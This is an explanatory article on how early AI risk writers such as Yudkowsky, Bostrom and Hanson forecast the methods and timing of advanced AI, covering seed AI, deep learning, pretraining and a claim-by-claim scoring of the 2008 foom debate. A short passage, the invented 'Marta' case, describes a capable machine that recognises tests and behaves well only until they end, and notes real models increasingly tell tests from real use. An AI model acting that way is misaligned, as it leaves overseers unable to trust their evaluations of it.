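# How early AI risk writers missed deep learning and language models, and what they have said about it since

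## Neural networks, language models and the writers whose forecasts are examined

Between about 2000 and 2014, a small group of writers, most famously Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, developed the argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. Much of their writing predates the success of deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's leading AI, and several of them expected people to build AI by other means. Instead, developers built language models, programs that learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, hold conversations, and help ordinary people with homework and office work. Critics have asked whether writers who missed this deserve much authority on what comes next. Some of the writers have conceded errors, some say the errors do not weaken their case for danger, and the dispute was still going on in 2026.

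### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function arranged in layers of simple units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights, also called parameters, hold everything the network has learned. They start out random, so the network's first outputs are useless.

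Training repeats one short cycle many times. For a network meant to name the object in a photograph, it runs like this:

1. The training program feeds in a photograph that a person has already labelled, and the network gives a probability for every possible label.
2. A formula turns the gap between those probabilities and the right label into a single number, the error or loss.
3. Calculus shows, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the loss.
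4. The program moves every weight a tiny step in that direction and goes on to the next photographs.

Each training step changes every weight *w* to *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is a small number that sets the step size. This procedure is called gradient descent, and deep learning uses it to train networks with many layers.

No programmer tells the network what to look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, gives the standard example of an image network, whose early layers come to detect edges and simple shapes and whose deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the data and the loss, but for the most part they cannot read what the network has learned, because it exists only as millions or billions of numbers. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares now describe such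 systems as "grown", in contrast to handcrafted software, in the *Resources for Chapter 2* on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even the parts that engineers design can be hard to explain. Another page of the site, *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, quotes a paper that introduced one such component and attributed its success to "divine benevolence".

### Pretraining on text

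A pretrained language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a very large body of human writing. A big one is called a large language model, or LLM. Text doesn't need human labels, as photographs do, because the right answer is whatever the writer put next. Developers can therefore train on a large part of the internet without paying anyone to label it. The usual loss is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1 bit when *p* is one half and about 10 bits when *p* is one in a thousand.

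It is not obvious that this exercise should teach a machine anything except spelling. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen set out step by step why it might, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), with rough figures for the loss per character of English:

| What the model has picked up | Loss, in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it guesses at random | 8 |
| Some letters are common, and spaces come every five characters or so | about 5 |
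| Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work | 3 to 4 |
| Which words keep company ("Jefferson" and "Washington") | just under 3 |
| Enough grammar that sentences start to make sense | about 2 |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| What a person achieves at the same guessing game | about 0.7 |

As a language model learns harder things, its predictions improve by less. By Branwen's estimate, a model that always matches "he" or "she" to the right name beats one that picks at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that someone in a story died ten sentences ago improves prediction even less. To gain those last fractions of a bit, a model has to capture some of the facts and reasoning that led people to write what they wrote. Branwen thought this argument was logically sound but doubted for years that the approach would work in practice, because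 it might have needed more text than exists or far larger networks than anyone could run. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that the approach does work, and that making neural networks larger, with more data and computation, is enough or nearly enough to produce general intelligence.

A pretrained model only continues text. In a second stage, called post-training, developers turn it into an assistant that follows instructions, partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

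### Symbolic AI and seed AI

For decades most AI researchers instead worked on symbolic AI, or GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), in which programmers write explicit rules and logical statements. A medical program of this kind might contain the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis", along with thousands of others and a procedure for chaining them together. Programmers can trace the program's conclusions to the rules that produced them, but they have to write every rule themselves.

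A seed AI is a hand-designed program meant to improve its own code until it exceeds human intelligence. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in a mailing list message, *Re: seed AI*, that he had invented the term, and explained it as an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) proposed building seed AI from many specialised parts, designed to work together on five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Once the whole system showed even feeble intelligence, it would begin to improve small pieces of itself, against measures of success that the programmers supplied, and it would take on larger pieces as its understanding grew. Seed AI was not a form of symbolic AI, and Yudkowsky sharply criticised programs that store a symbol labelled "hamburger" but contain no knowledge of hamburgers. He was equally critical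 of the hope that intelligence would emerge from one simple process, which he called "physics envy". He placed neural networks among the standalone tools that might help in the early stages of a project but could not substitute for a mind.

| | Symbolic AI | Seed AI | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its abilities | Rules that programmers write | Parts that programmers design, then the program's own redesign | Weights that training adjusts to fit data |
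| How it gets better | Programmers add or correct rules | The program rewrites its code | Developers train a larger network, or train it longer or better |
| Who can follow its workings | The programmers | The program itself, if the plan succeeds | Largely nobody |

The bottom row matters for Yudkowsky's picture of self-improvement because a language model's abilities are stored in its weights. The code that runs the model is fairly short, and a model that read all of it would learn little about its own abilities.

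### The writers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins (EA Forum, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, the web forum where much of the argument has taken place. Most of the criticism of early forecasts concerns his, and in 2022 it became a debate about whether people should defer to him, moving their views towards his because of who he is rather than because of his arguments.

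Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was a software engineer at Google before joining the institute. According to MIRI's *Our Team*, he was the main author of most of its "agent foundations" research agenda, which covers mathematical work on how an advanced AI would reason and choose. Rob Bensinger works on communications at MIRI and has often explained or defended its positions in public.

Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, from its founding in 2005 until it closed in April 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the case for AI risk to readers who had never heard of LessWrong.

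Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is included here as a critic. He shared the other writers' interest in machines that surpass people and was a research associate at Bostrom's institute, but he rejected Yudkowsky's expectation of a fast takeoff, or "foom", in which AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman within days to months, usually in one project. The two debated this in 2008, and MIRI published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* in 2013.

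Gwern Branwen, whose account of pretraining appears above, matters because he wrote a long essay on the scaling hypothesis in 2020, when he thought most researchers dismissed it, and because he admitted in that essay that he had once been a sceptic.

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and then co-founded the company DeepMind in 2010 to build general-purpose AI that learns for itself. He is a useful comparison because he took the danger of superhuman AI seriously, as Yudkowsky did, and bet on learning systems.

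### Six events, 2012 to 2023

- **September 2012, AlexNet.** Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a network with 60 million weights to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It won the field's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning went from a minority interest to the leading approach within a few years.
- **March 2016, AlphaGo.** DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. It combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, which is training by reward for success. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, wrote as DeepMind's chief executive that the result came a decade earlier than many had predicted. Google's account after the match admitted that it had surprised DeepMind too.
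- **June 2017, the transformer.** Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced a network design that relies on "attention", a way of weighing each part of a text against the others. They tested it on translation and on parsing English sentences. It spread the work across many chips at once and trained in much less time than earlier designs, which made very large language models practical.
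- **May 2020, GPT-3.** The AI company OpenAI described a transformer with 175 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion weights. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* picked out the surprise: GPT-3 could do tasks nobody had specifically trained it for, after seeing a few examples or none, and the smaller model mostly could not.
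- **November 2022, ChatGPT.** OpenAI gave the public a free chat window onto a post-trained model. Language models became a household product.
- **March 2023, GPT-4.** OpenAI released a markedly stronger model. The early writers' fullest public reckonings with their own forecasts came after it.

### Four things a forecaster can miss

"They didn't see it coming" can mean several things, and people on both sides of the dispute slide between them. A writer may have failed to foresee:

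- (a) the method, meaning which technique would produce powerful AI;
- (b) the timing, where a forecast can miss by being too early as well as too late;
- (c) the path, meaning what AI systems would be like on the way to superhuman ability;
- (d) the difficulty of safety, meaning how hard it would be to make such systems do what people intend, and nothing disastrous.

The path includes whether the machines would seem human-like, whether their abilities would be even, and how many people would use them before they became dangerous. Chatbots trained on human writing often do seem human-like. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current systems "jagged" because the same system can excel on a difficult test and fail at something basic, and it puts the number of users at almost a billion. A writer who pictured a machine in one laboratory, useless to the public until it outclassed everyone,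 got the path wrong even if they named neural networks as the method.

Enough has happened to check many forecasts about method and path, and some about timing. Far fewer forecasts about safety can be checked, because the strongest warnings concern machines far more capable than people, and nobody has built one. A person's track record, meaning their past forecasts compared with what happened, therefore provides the least evidence on safety, the most important question here.

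A forecaster's confidence also matters in judging a forecast. Forecasters are well calibrated if the claims they give 90% confidence prove true 90% of the time. The arrival of language models counts heavily against someone who gave seed AI a 95% chance, but only slightly against someone who gave it 30%.

An invented case shows how a person can be wrong about method and right about safety. In 1995 an engineer called Marta predicts that the first machine able to do most human jobs will run on two million hand-written rules of common sense. She also predicts that its builders will struggle to make it safe, because they will have to rely on tests, and a clever enough machine will recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Thirty years later the most capable machines are neural networks, with none of Marta's rules in them, and suppose that their builders run into exactly the trouble she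 described. She was wrong about the method, but her warning never depended on it. All it needed was a capable machine and builders who rely on tests. (Real systems have gone part of the way: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, though noticing a test is not the same as behaving well because of it.)

Marta might instead have expected trouble because the machine would obey every rule to the letter, including the badly worded ones. Her belief that the machine would have written rules is then a crux, a belief whose reversal would change the conclusion that rests on it. If there are no written rules, her argument fails. Safety may still turn out to be hard, but she would then have been right by luck, and anyone who wanted to believe it in advance would need a different argument.

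## What early writers expected AI to be built from, 1965 to 2008

Marta's case depended on where a machine's abilities would come from, and the early writers disagreed about that. Some expected them to come mainly from faster computers, usually running a learning process borrowed from the brain. Yudkowsky expected them to come from a correct theory of intelligence, which a few gifted people would turn into a program.

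The discussion goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and Yudkowsky's seed AI was a plan to start one deliberately.

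Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuits, and he did not expect programmers to write all of it by hand. He had a theory, since forgotten, about how groups of brain cells store meanings, and he thought the machine's designers would first need to understand more about the brain, or about thought, or both. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki that collects such forecasts, lists his predicted date as 2000, which was decades too early. He was right about neural circuits, but today's systems do not support his reasons for expecting them.

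### Forecasts from computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to predict from hardware when machines would be as capable as people. He estimated roughly how much computing it takes to match the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye that detects edges and motion, and scaled that figure up to the whole brain. In 1998 he put the retina at about 10⁹ instructions per second and took the brain to be some 100,000 times larger, so a machine as capable as a person would need about 10¹⁴. In 1988, with a lower estimate for the brain, he had expected such machines by 2010. By 1998 he expected cheap ones in the 2020s.

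Moravec's more important claim was that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers' computers do. That describes the years since 2012 well. But he said little about training, and his figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second is the computing power needed to run a mind that already knows things. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, or about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3. A computer running at Moravec's figure would need about a century to do that. He also expected capable robots much sooner than they came.

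Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and popular writer, plotted the falling price of computation across the twentieth century and extrapolated the trend. In 2001 he estimated that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain by about 2023, and that of the whole human race by about 2049. His best-known prediction is a "singularity" in 2045, when machine intelligence would transform the world beyond anything people can foresee. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, judges that he got this date largely by extrapolating hardware trends and adding a guess. He expected the software to come from scientists scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its methods. Cheap computation did turn out to matter enormously, but researchers developed language models without scanning brains.

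Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) set out a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom estimated that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second and expected computers to reach the upper figure between 2015 and 2024, which the largest supercomputers did. For the software, he suggested artificial neural networks with learning rules taken from the cortex, a sensible starting structure and a rich flow of sensory input. In a later postscript, he said he had meant only to present the case in favour, and he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below one half. Few texts of the period came closer to what happened, because Bostrom expected faster hardware to make large learning networks possible. But he also expected engineers to get the learning rule from neuroscience, and they mostly used gradient descent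 instead.

### The Singularity Institute's designs

Yudkowsky started with similar dates but moved away from them. In January 2001 a member of a futurist mailing list recalled that Yudkowsky's date for the singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008, and asked why. Yudkowsky answered that he no longer pictured seed AI as a project for all of humanity, with its computers networked together, because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary PCs. He had also cut his estimate of the necessary computing power by three or four orders of magnitude. He reasoned that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a fast processor could do in sequence.

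If Moravec's figure is cut by the same amount, between ten and a hundred desktop PCs of 2001 would have been enough. Training GPT-3 on such a cluster would take at least 100,000 years. The comparison shows how much Yudkowsky expected good design to make up for limited computing power. It doesn't refute him, because he was talking about a program that nobody has written, and perhaps a well-designed mind could run on so little.

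In October 2001, Yudkowsky's forecast curve peaked between 2008 and 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and at 2020, assuming that a Singularity Institute existed and that there was no nuclear war or similar disruption. If the 5% figures are the chances of a date before 2005 and of one after 2020, he put about 90% on the fifteen years between. What he forecast did not happen in that period. The forecast was partly a work schedule, since his earlier planning document, *The Plan to Singularity*, had set 2010 as the target and explained why 2005 would be better.

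*Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky's AI design, went through several drafts. Yudkowsky (1998), still a teenager, announced the first as a "fairly massive tome" that was about half finished. He listed chapters on "domdules" (modules that each handle one domain), joining them into a model of the world, symbols, memory, self-adapting code, self-awareness, goals, and "self-swallowing compilers". None of the finished chapters was about learning from data, though the one on self-adapting code came closest. Yudkowsky (2000) announced that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived" when version 2.0a came out.

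When Yudkowsky explained seed AI in his 1999 message, he wrote that he certainly wasn't worrying about it becoming a "nemesis of humanity". So he described how people would build AI before he argued that it might destroy them.

**Flare.** In July 2001 the Singularity Institute launched a project to create Flare, a programming language that would make it easier for an AI to rewrite its own code. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) quotes Yudkowsky as explaining that existing tools for AI were inadequate. Most programs are plain text, so a program that modifies one must first work out what each line is for. Flare would instead store programs and their data as XML, which wraps every item in labelled tags, so that notes could be added to any item without disturbing the rest. In an example from the Singularity Institute (2001), one part of a program describes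 a man called Bob, who has hands and legs, and another part adds his military rank without changing the original description.

The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) explained how the Flare programming language would help an AI improve itself. A programmer marks a piece of code with a rule, for instance that it must have no side effects, and attaches a set of tests. The AI reads these notes to find out what the code does, then changes the code directly. Flare raises an error if the change breaks the rule. Otherwise the AI runs the tests and compares the result with the old version. In this loop, the AI learns only about its own code and uses no data about the outside world. The institute estimated that at least nine-tenths of self-improving AI was cognitive science and had very little to do with programming languages. Flare had no working version at its launch, and according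 to a short entry on the Tcl wiki, a programmers' site, it attracted no interest and died out.

**Levels of Organization in General Intelligence.** The cognitive science was the subject of Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, and here learning has a large place.

| Level | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Runs everything above it | Programmers |
| Senses | Pick out edges, shading and other features of raw input | Programmers, for the most part |
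| Concepts | Hold what many experiences have in common, such as "butterfly" | The AI, which learns them |
| Thoughts | Combine concepts into a new mental picture, such as a triangular light bulb | The AI, which makes them up on the spot |
| Deliberation | Strings thoughts together to explain, plan or design | The AI, through the thoughts it forms |

Yudkowsky thought the second-worst error in AI was failing to distinguish what programmers can build in from what a system must learn. He argued that a programmer who tried to write down the concept of a butterfly would leave out nearly everything a person learns by seeing butterflies. If programmers had to supply a few concepts to start the system, it should replace them with its own as early as possible.

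The worst error was to copy the surface of thought without the processes that produce it. Yudkowsky illustrated this with imaginary researchers who want a machine to add but don't know how addition works. They type in facts one at a time, such as "twenty-one plus sixteen equals thirty-seven", though a full list for 32-bit numbers would need about 18 billion billion entries. In the story, philosophers write about the deep problem of what "thirty-seven" means, and futurists blame the project's failure on a lack of computing power, which is roughly how Moravec and Kurzweil explained the state of AI.

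In this design the AI learns its concepts, but people have to design the learner, one part at a time. Deep learning needs far less design. AlexNet's early layers learned from photographs to detect edges, the level that Yudkowsky thought most suitable for programmers to write directly. He was right that concepts have to come from experience, but he overestimated how much else people would have to design. The paper also includes the condition under which he might be wrong. He wrote that neural networks could learn any problem with a "sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power", meaning one where the effects of small changes make it clear enough which way to go, and available computing power later grew enormously.

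By 2005 Yudkowsky had a newer theory and was looking for programmers to implement it. Ben Garfinkel's 2022 essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes Yudkowsky's recruitment page, *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer*, which describes a trade-off between the depth of the theory, the time needed, and the number and cleverness of the people. Yudkowsky thought the new theory was deep enough to save time and manpower, but that the few people still needed "will have to be brilliant". He knew some who had understood the 2002 paper on first reading and still fell short. The trade-off doesn't include data or computing power. Yudkowsky later asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, but he wrote the recruitment page after that.

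### Why Yudkowsky thought builders must understand minds

Most arguments over Eliezer Yudkowsky's record concern a few posts he wrote for the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2007 and 2008. *The "Outside the Box" Box* (2007) makes fun of people who think they are being original when they propose neural networks, an idea that was by then thirty years old. *Logical or Connectionist AI?* (2008) rejects the habit of sorting all AI into a logical camp and a neural-network camp. In that post he also wrote that traditional symbolic AI, or GOFAI, would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. The common charge that he backed symbolic AI is therefore wrong as stated.

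His positive argument runs through *Failure by Analogy* and *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, both from late 2008. It goes roughly like this:

1. To build a thing by design, you need to know why it works. Someone who knows only that birds somehow fly will find it hard to build a flying machine. They need the concept of lift.
2. Resemblance does not give you that knowledge, because two things can share one property and no others. A neural network is parallel and interconnected like a human brain, but so is the brain of an earthworm.
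3. People who hoped to get AI by running neural networks on powerful computers, by typing in enough facts, or by waiting for it to emerge from the internet could point to resemblance or size. They could not explain why intelligence should follow.
4. Two methods would work without any such explanation, given enough time and computing. One is to copy the human brain in detail and the other is to evolve an AI by natural selection. Evolution has already produced intelligence once, and a working brain is there to copy.
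5. So nobody had good grounds for expecting intelligence from the methods in step 3.

Step 5 follows well enough if the premises hold. They don't support the stronger conclusion that those methods would fail, because people can hold a true belief for bad reasons.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. Critics have pointed to the Montgolfier brothers, who flew a hot-air balloon in 1783 while believing that smoke lifted it. They had seen cloth rise over a fire, and they could build, test and try again. Yudkowsky had written only that building without theory is hard, so the balloon does not strictly refute him, but deep learning developed in much the same way. Researchers found out what worked by trying it, and theory came later, if at all.

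I think the fourth premise is a bigger problem for the argument. Evolution produced minds without foresight or understanding, by keeping small changes that helped. Gradient descent also makes small changes that help, and it produces machinery nobody designed. Yudkowsky even suggested in *Failure by Analogy* that brains might owe their power less to neurons than to "the cumulative selection pressure put into the design", and training puts cumulative pressure on a network's weights. In 2008 there were good reasons to doubt that gradient descent could get as far as evolution had, since networks were small and it only tunes a layout that people have chosen. But treating evolution as an exception and not gradient descent required a reason of that kind, and the posts mainly offer the point that looking like a brain proves nothing.

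Yudkowsky thought builders had to understand an AI to make it work at all, and also to make it safe, because they needed to be sure it would keep its goals as it rewrote itself. When an enthusiast praised neural networks for solving problems in ways that nobody understood, he answered in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* that not knowing how your AI works is bad. Another of his posts, *Above-Average AI Scientists*, describes a well-funded corporate researcher who was hurrying to write code and had not looked for a theory precise enough "to permit stable self-improvement". Deep learning has shown that builders can make an AI work without understanding it, but has not settled whether they need that understanding to be sure the AI will keep its goals.

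### Scorn for the marketing, or a failed forecast?

Yudkowsky's defenders read the posts as complaints about hype. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* he wrote that thirty years without success did not justify any particular conclusion about neural networks, and he objected only to people who still called them revolutionary. The same post warmly describes a robot that ran on a neural network. In an earlier 2008 post he showed that a simple network with the right weights gives exactly the same answers as naive Bayes, a standard statistical method, and guessed that this was one reason networks often worked. In a 2010 discussion he dismissed the projects that advertised themselves as artificial general intelligence, but added that a sane academic with a real piece of the solution would just call it AI.

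Critics say Yudkowsky was making a forecast and got it wrong. He told one commenter that he was "no fan of neurons". In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), he pictured someone who builds a big interconnected network and waits for intelligence to emerge, "and nothing happens. Why should it?" He liked the robot because its builders knew how its network worked. They had given each of its roughly twenty neurons a name and its own equation, worked out from a detailed study of biology. That is nearly the opposite of how a network is made when it learns billions of weights that nobody can read.

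He wrote about neural networks repeatedly and with contempt, which is hard to reconcile with some defenders' suggestion that he might have privately expected more of them and kept quiet to avoid speeding up their development. He could have avoided the subject. He could also have published a cryptographic hash of his forecast, a kind of fingerprint of the secret text, and revealed the text later to prove he had made it.

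Neural networks were not impressive in 2008. Their advocates could point to little beyond winning results on handwritten digits, and most people who followed the field thought serious success was very far away. There were some hints of later success. In a 2007 lecture at Google, Geoffrey Hinton, later one of the makers of AlexNet, showed a network that learned, without labels, to compress images of handwritten characters through a narrow middle layer and reconstruct them. A second, small network then learned to name the characters. ChatGPT's training followed the same pattern, with a long first stage on unlabelled data and a short second stage for the task itself.

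Neither reading fits everything he wrote. He never put a date or a probability on neural networks failing, and the texts don't show that he ruled them out. But his own institute spent those years on hand-designed minds, and a student who took these posts as career advice in 2008 would have kept away from deep learning. He was wrong about method, though the error was common. His 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, describes neural networks as opaque tools that had grown in power over decades of slow tweaking. Its "nightmare scenario" is a world with a stock of mature, powerful and public techniques that add up to dangerous AI but are no use for building safe AI. He presented this as a possibility to avoid and didn't estimate how likely it was. This passage anticipates his current position better than any other from the period.

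### Shane Legg's forecast

On his blog, in posts from around 2009 to 2011, Legg forecast roughly human-level AI, with 2025 as the most likely year. His average was 2028 because the forecast had a long tail of later dates. He argued, as Moravec and Kurzweil had, that computers would be powerful enough by then. He gave equal weight to neuroscience. Discoveries in the mid-2000s about how the brain learns excited him, and he thought AI researchers could reproduce the main parts and join them with reinforcement learning. DeepMind began with much the same plan.

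Whether Legg's date of 2025 was right depends on what counts as human-level, since current systems are much better at some tasks than others, but very few dates predicted at that time have held up so well. He was also right that the systems would learn and that computing power would largely set the pace. But neuroscience played little part. Most of the brain-inspired work from DeepMind's early years has dropped out of use, and the transformer owes very little to biology. Legg's forecast held up because growth in computing was enough without the discoveries about the brain he was counting on. If AI had needed a working theory of the brain first, his date would probably have slipped, as Good's did.

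## The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and how later progress scored it

Robin Hanson was the most persistent critic of Yudkowsky's belief that a few people with the right theory could build a mind. The two debated in posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, and again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. The collected exchange runs to 741 pages, and little of it concerns neural networks. They disagreed about whether one project could suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Along the way they made forecasts about computing power, data and the AI industry, and later attempts to score the debate mostly use those.

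### What each of them expected

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for making tools. It keeps its best inventions to itself, uses each generation to build the next, and reveals itself only when it can undercut most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working, and compared UberTool to Douglas Engelbart's work. Engelbart saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed any big idea, but argued that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why AI should be different.

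Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A better mouse helps an engineer a little but leaves the engineer's brain as it was, whereas a program that rewrites itself can become better at making further improvements. He imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he borrowed. A small programming team would add some deep insights of its own to the published science and write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, leading to an intelligence explosion that would take weeks or hours, not years. He estimated that about ten insights were missing, though he said one or two might be enough. He also roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person's.

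Hanson suggested to Yudkowsky that economic output would have to rise by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, a number critics often quote as Yudkowsky's own. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded wrong except for the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology, and that it might take "some number of years" to bring the AI to the critical point. Garfinkel's essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* includes this reply in a footnote and argues, fairly, that the forecast is still extreme even with ten orders of magnitude and a delay.

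Hanson also thought that machine intelligence would make the economy grow very fast, but he expected the growth to come from many firms and machines trading with one another, with no single winner. He thought the first such machines were slightly more likely to be brain emulations (detailed scans of human brains, run as software) than programs written by people. He thought a mind's power came mostly from what it knew. He argued that if someone gave a group of people better brains and left them in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has far more accumulated knowledge.

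This led Hanson to praise Cyc, a symbolic AI project run by Douglas Lenat. Cyc's staff enter facts by hand as logical relations, for example that Bob works as an engineer, and a reasoning program combines them to draw conclusions. Hanson admired its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky proposed testing Cyc by replacing every English word in the database with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. He thought it might still be able to count.

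In the comments, Hanson wrote that machines able to use Cyc should arrive well before machines able to use ordinary human writing. Another commenter asked whether anyone really imagined an AI that skipped Cyc and went straight to Wikipedia, then Google Books and the open web, which is roughly how GPT-3 got its knowledge.

### Why Yudkowsky expected so little computing

Yudkowsky pointed out that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte (about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes), so whatever builds a human mind must be short. He added that the brain, as neuroscientists describe it, doesn't look all that complicated next to an operating system. Garfinkel finds this plausible and infers that, in principle, roughly ten million lines of code could produce a system that learns to do anything a given person can do. Yudkowsky's premise has held up very well, but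 his conclusion about hardware didn't follow from it, because a short program can still need an enormous amount of computing. A few hundred lines of code are enough to define GPT-3's network, but training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

Yudkowsky also relied on the gap between people and chimpanzees. You can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", he wrote, but you cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He argued that chimpanzees have mostly the same brain design as people, so a small change in design must have made an enormous difference. Human brains are also about four times larger, but he gave this little weight because he thought most of the difference was "almost certainly algorithmic". Hanson answered that humans had made a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate culture. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation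 with Robin Hanson*, he traced that ability to several modest improvements in the brain.

Language models are a reason to take size more seriously than Yudkowsky did. GPT-3 far outperformed GPT-2 with nearly the same design and many more weights, so a leap in ability is weak evidence of a new design. Chimpanzees are still some evidence against Hanson's view, because one raised in a house full of books doesn't learn chemistry. The brain must explain part of the difference between chimpanzees and humans, but its size could matter as much as its design.

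Yudkowsky's remaining argument was that natural selection is a simple procedure and still produced the human mind. This is good evidence that a simple procedure can be enough, but it doesn't suggest that the procedure will need little computation, since natural selection worked on whole populations of animals for hundreds of millions of years. Anyone who used evolution as a model for building AI should have expected a simple method that needed an enormous amount of computation. OpenAI's approach was much closer to that than to building AI on a desktop in a basement.

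### The forecasts, claim by claim

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) searched the book for claims that events had since tested. For each claim it asked which man's reader would have been less surprised by what happened. The same test, applied up to late 2026, gives roughly this:

| Claim about | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Algorithms matter most; a desktop may do | Cheaper hardware drives most advances | Developers used vastly more computing for each new generation | Hanson |
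| Data | Good design can replace most human knowledge | Accumulated knowledge is essential | Models learn from a large share of all human writing | Hanson |
| Simplicity of architecture | A few deep insights | A mass of small improvements | One simple design, with endless refinements | Disputed |
| Generality | One system can learn many jobs | Many partly specialised tools | One model writes code, essays and proofs | Yudkowsky |
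| Leading firms | One small team | Many competitors | A few very large companies, months apart | Hanson |
| Speed | Weeks or hours, once it starts | Fast growth across the whole economy | Rapid gains over years, with products on sale throughout | Hanson so far |
| Self-improvement | One program rewrites itself | Firms and machines improve one another | AI does much of the work in AI laboratories, and people direct it | Open |
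| Cyc | Nearly worthless | Promising | Leading models have no need of it | Yudkowsky |
| Emulations | Written AI comes first | Emulations slightly more likely to come first | Emulations look as distant as in 2008 | Yudkowsky |

The count matters less than it seems, because some of these claims were far more important to the argument than others. Cyc was a side issue. Hanson held the emulation forecast only slightly more strongly than the alternative, but it was more important to him, and he later wrote a book about such a world. For this reason, Scott Alexander thought the progress of machine learning had made Hanson's whole position less relevant, as he wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Computing power was central for Yudkowsky, since a project that needs a huge data centre cannot stay in a basement or grow overnight unnoticed.

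Yudkowsky's clearest miss was on computation. According to a comment under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, better algorithms reduced the computing needed to match AlexNet by a factor of about 44 between 2012 and 2020, while the computing used in the largest training runs rose more than 10,000-fold. After the 2011 debate, a year before AlexNet, Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". AlexNet nearly fit that description, since it ran an old kind of network on new graphics chips.

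One defender of Yudkowsky argued that people in 2008 would have got a long way on their own hardware if they had been sent today's research papers, but would still have had to invent the transformer if they had been sent only today's chips. Another noted that a decent language model now runs on a laptop, so thinking may need little computing power even if learning needs a lot. Yudkowsky himself told the researcher Richard Ngo in 2021 that heavy computing reflected the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" and not a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, since no experiment so far rules out a human-level program that runs on an old desktop. But his 2008 forecast was about what real researchers would do, given their limitations, and a reader who trusted it would have ignored the laboratories that mattered.

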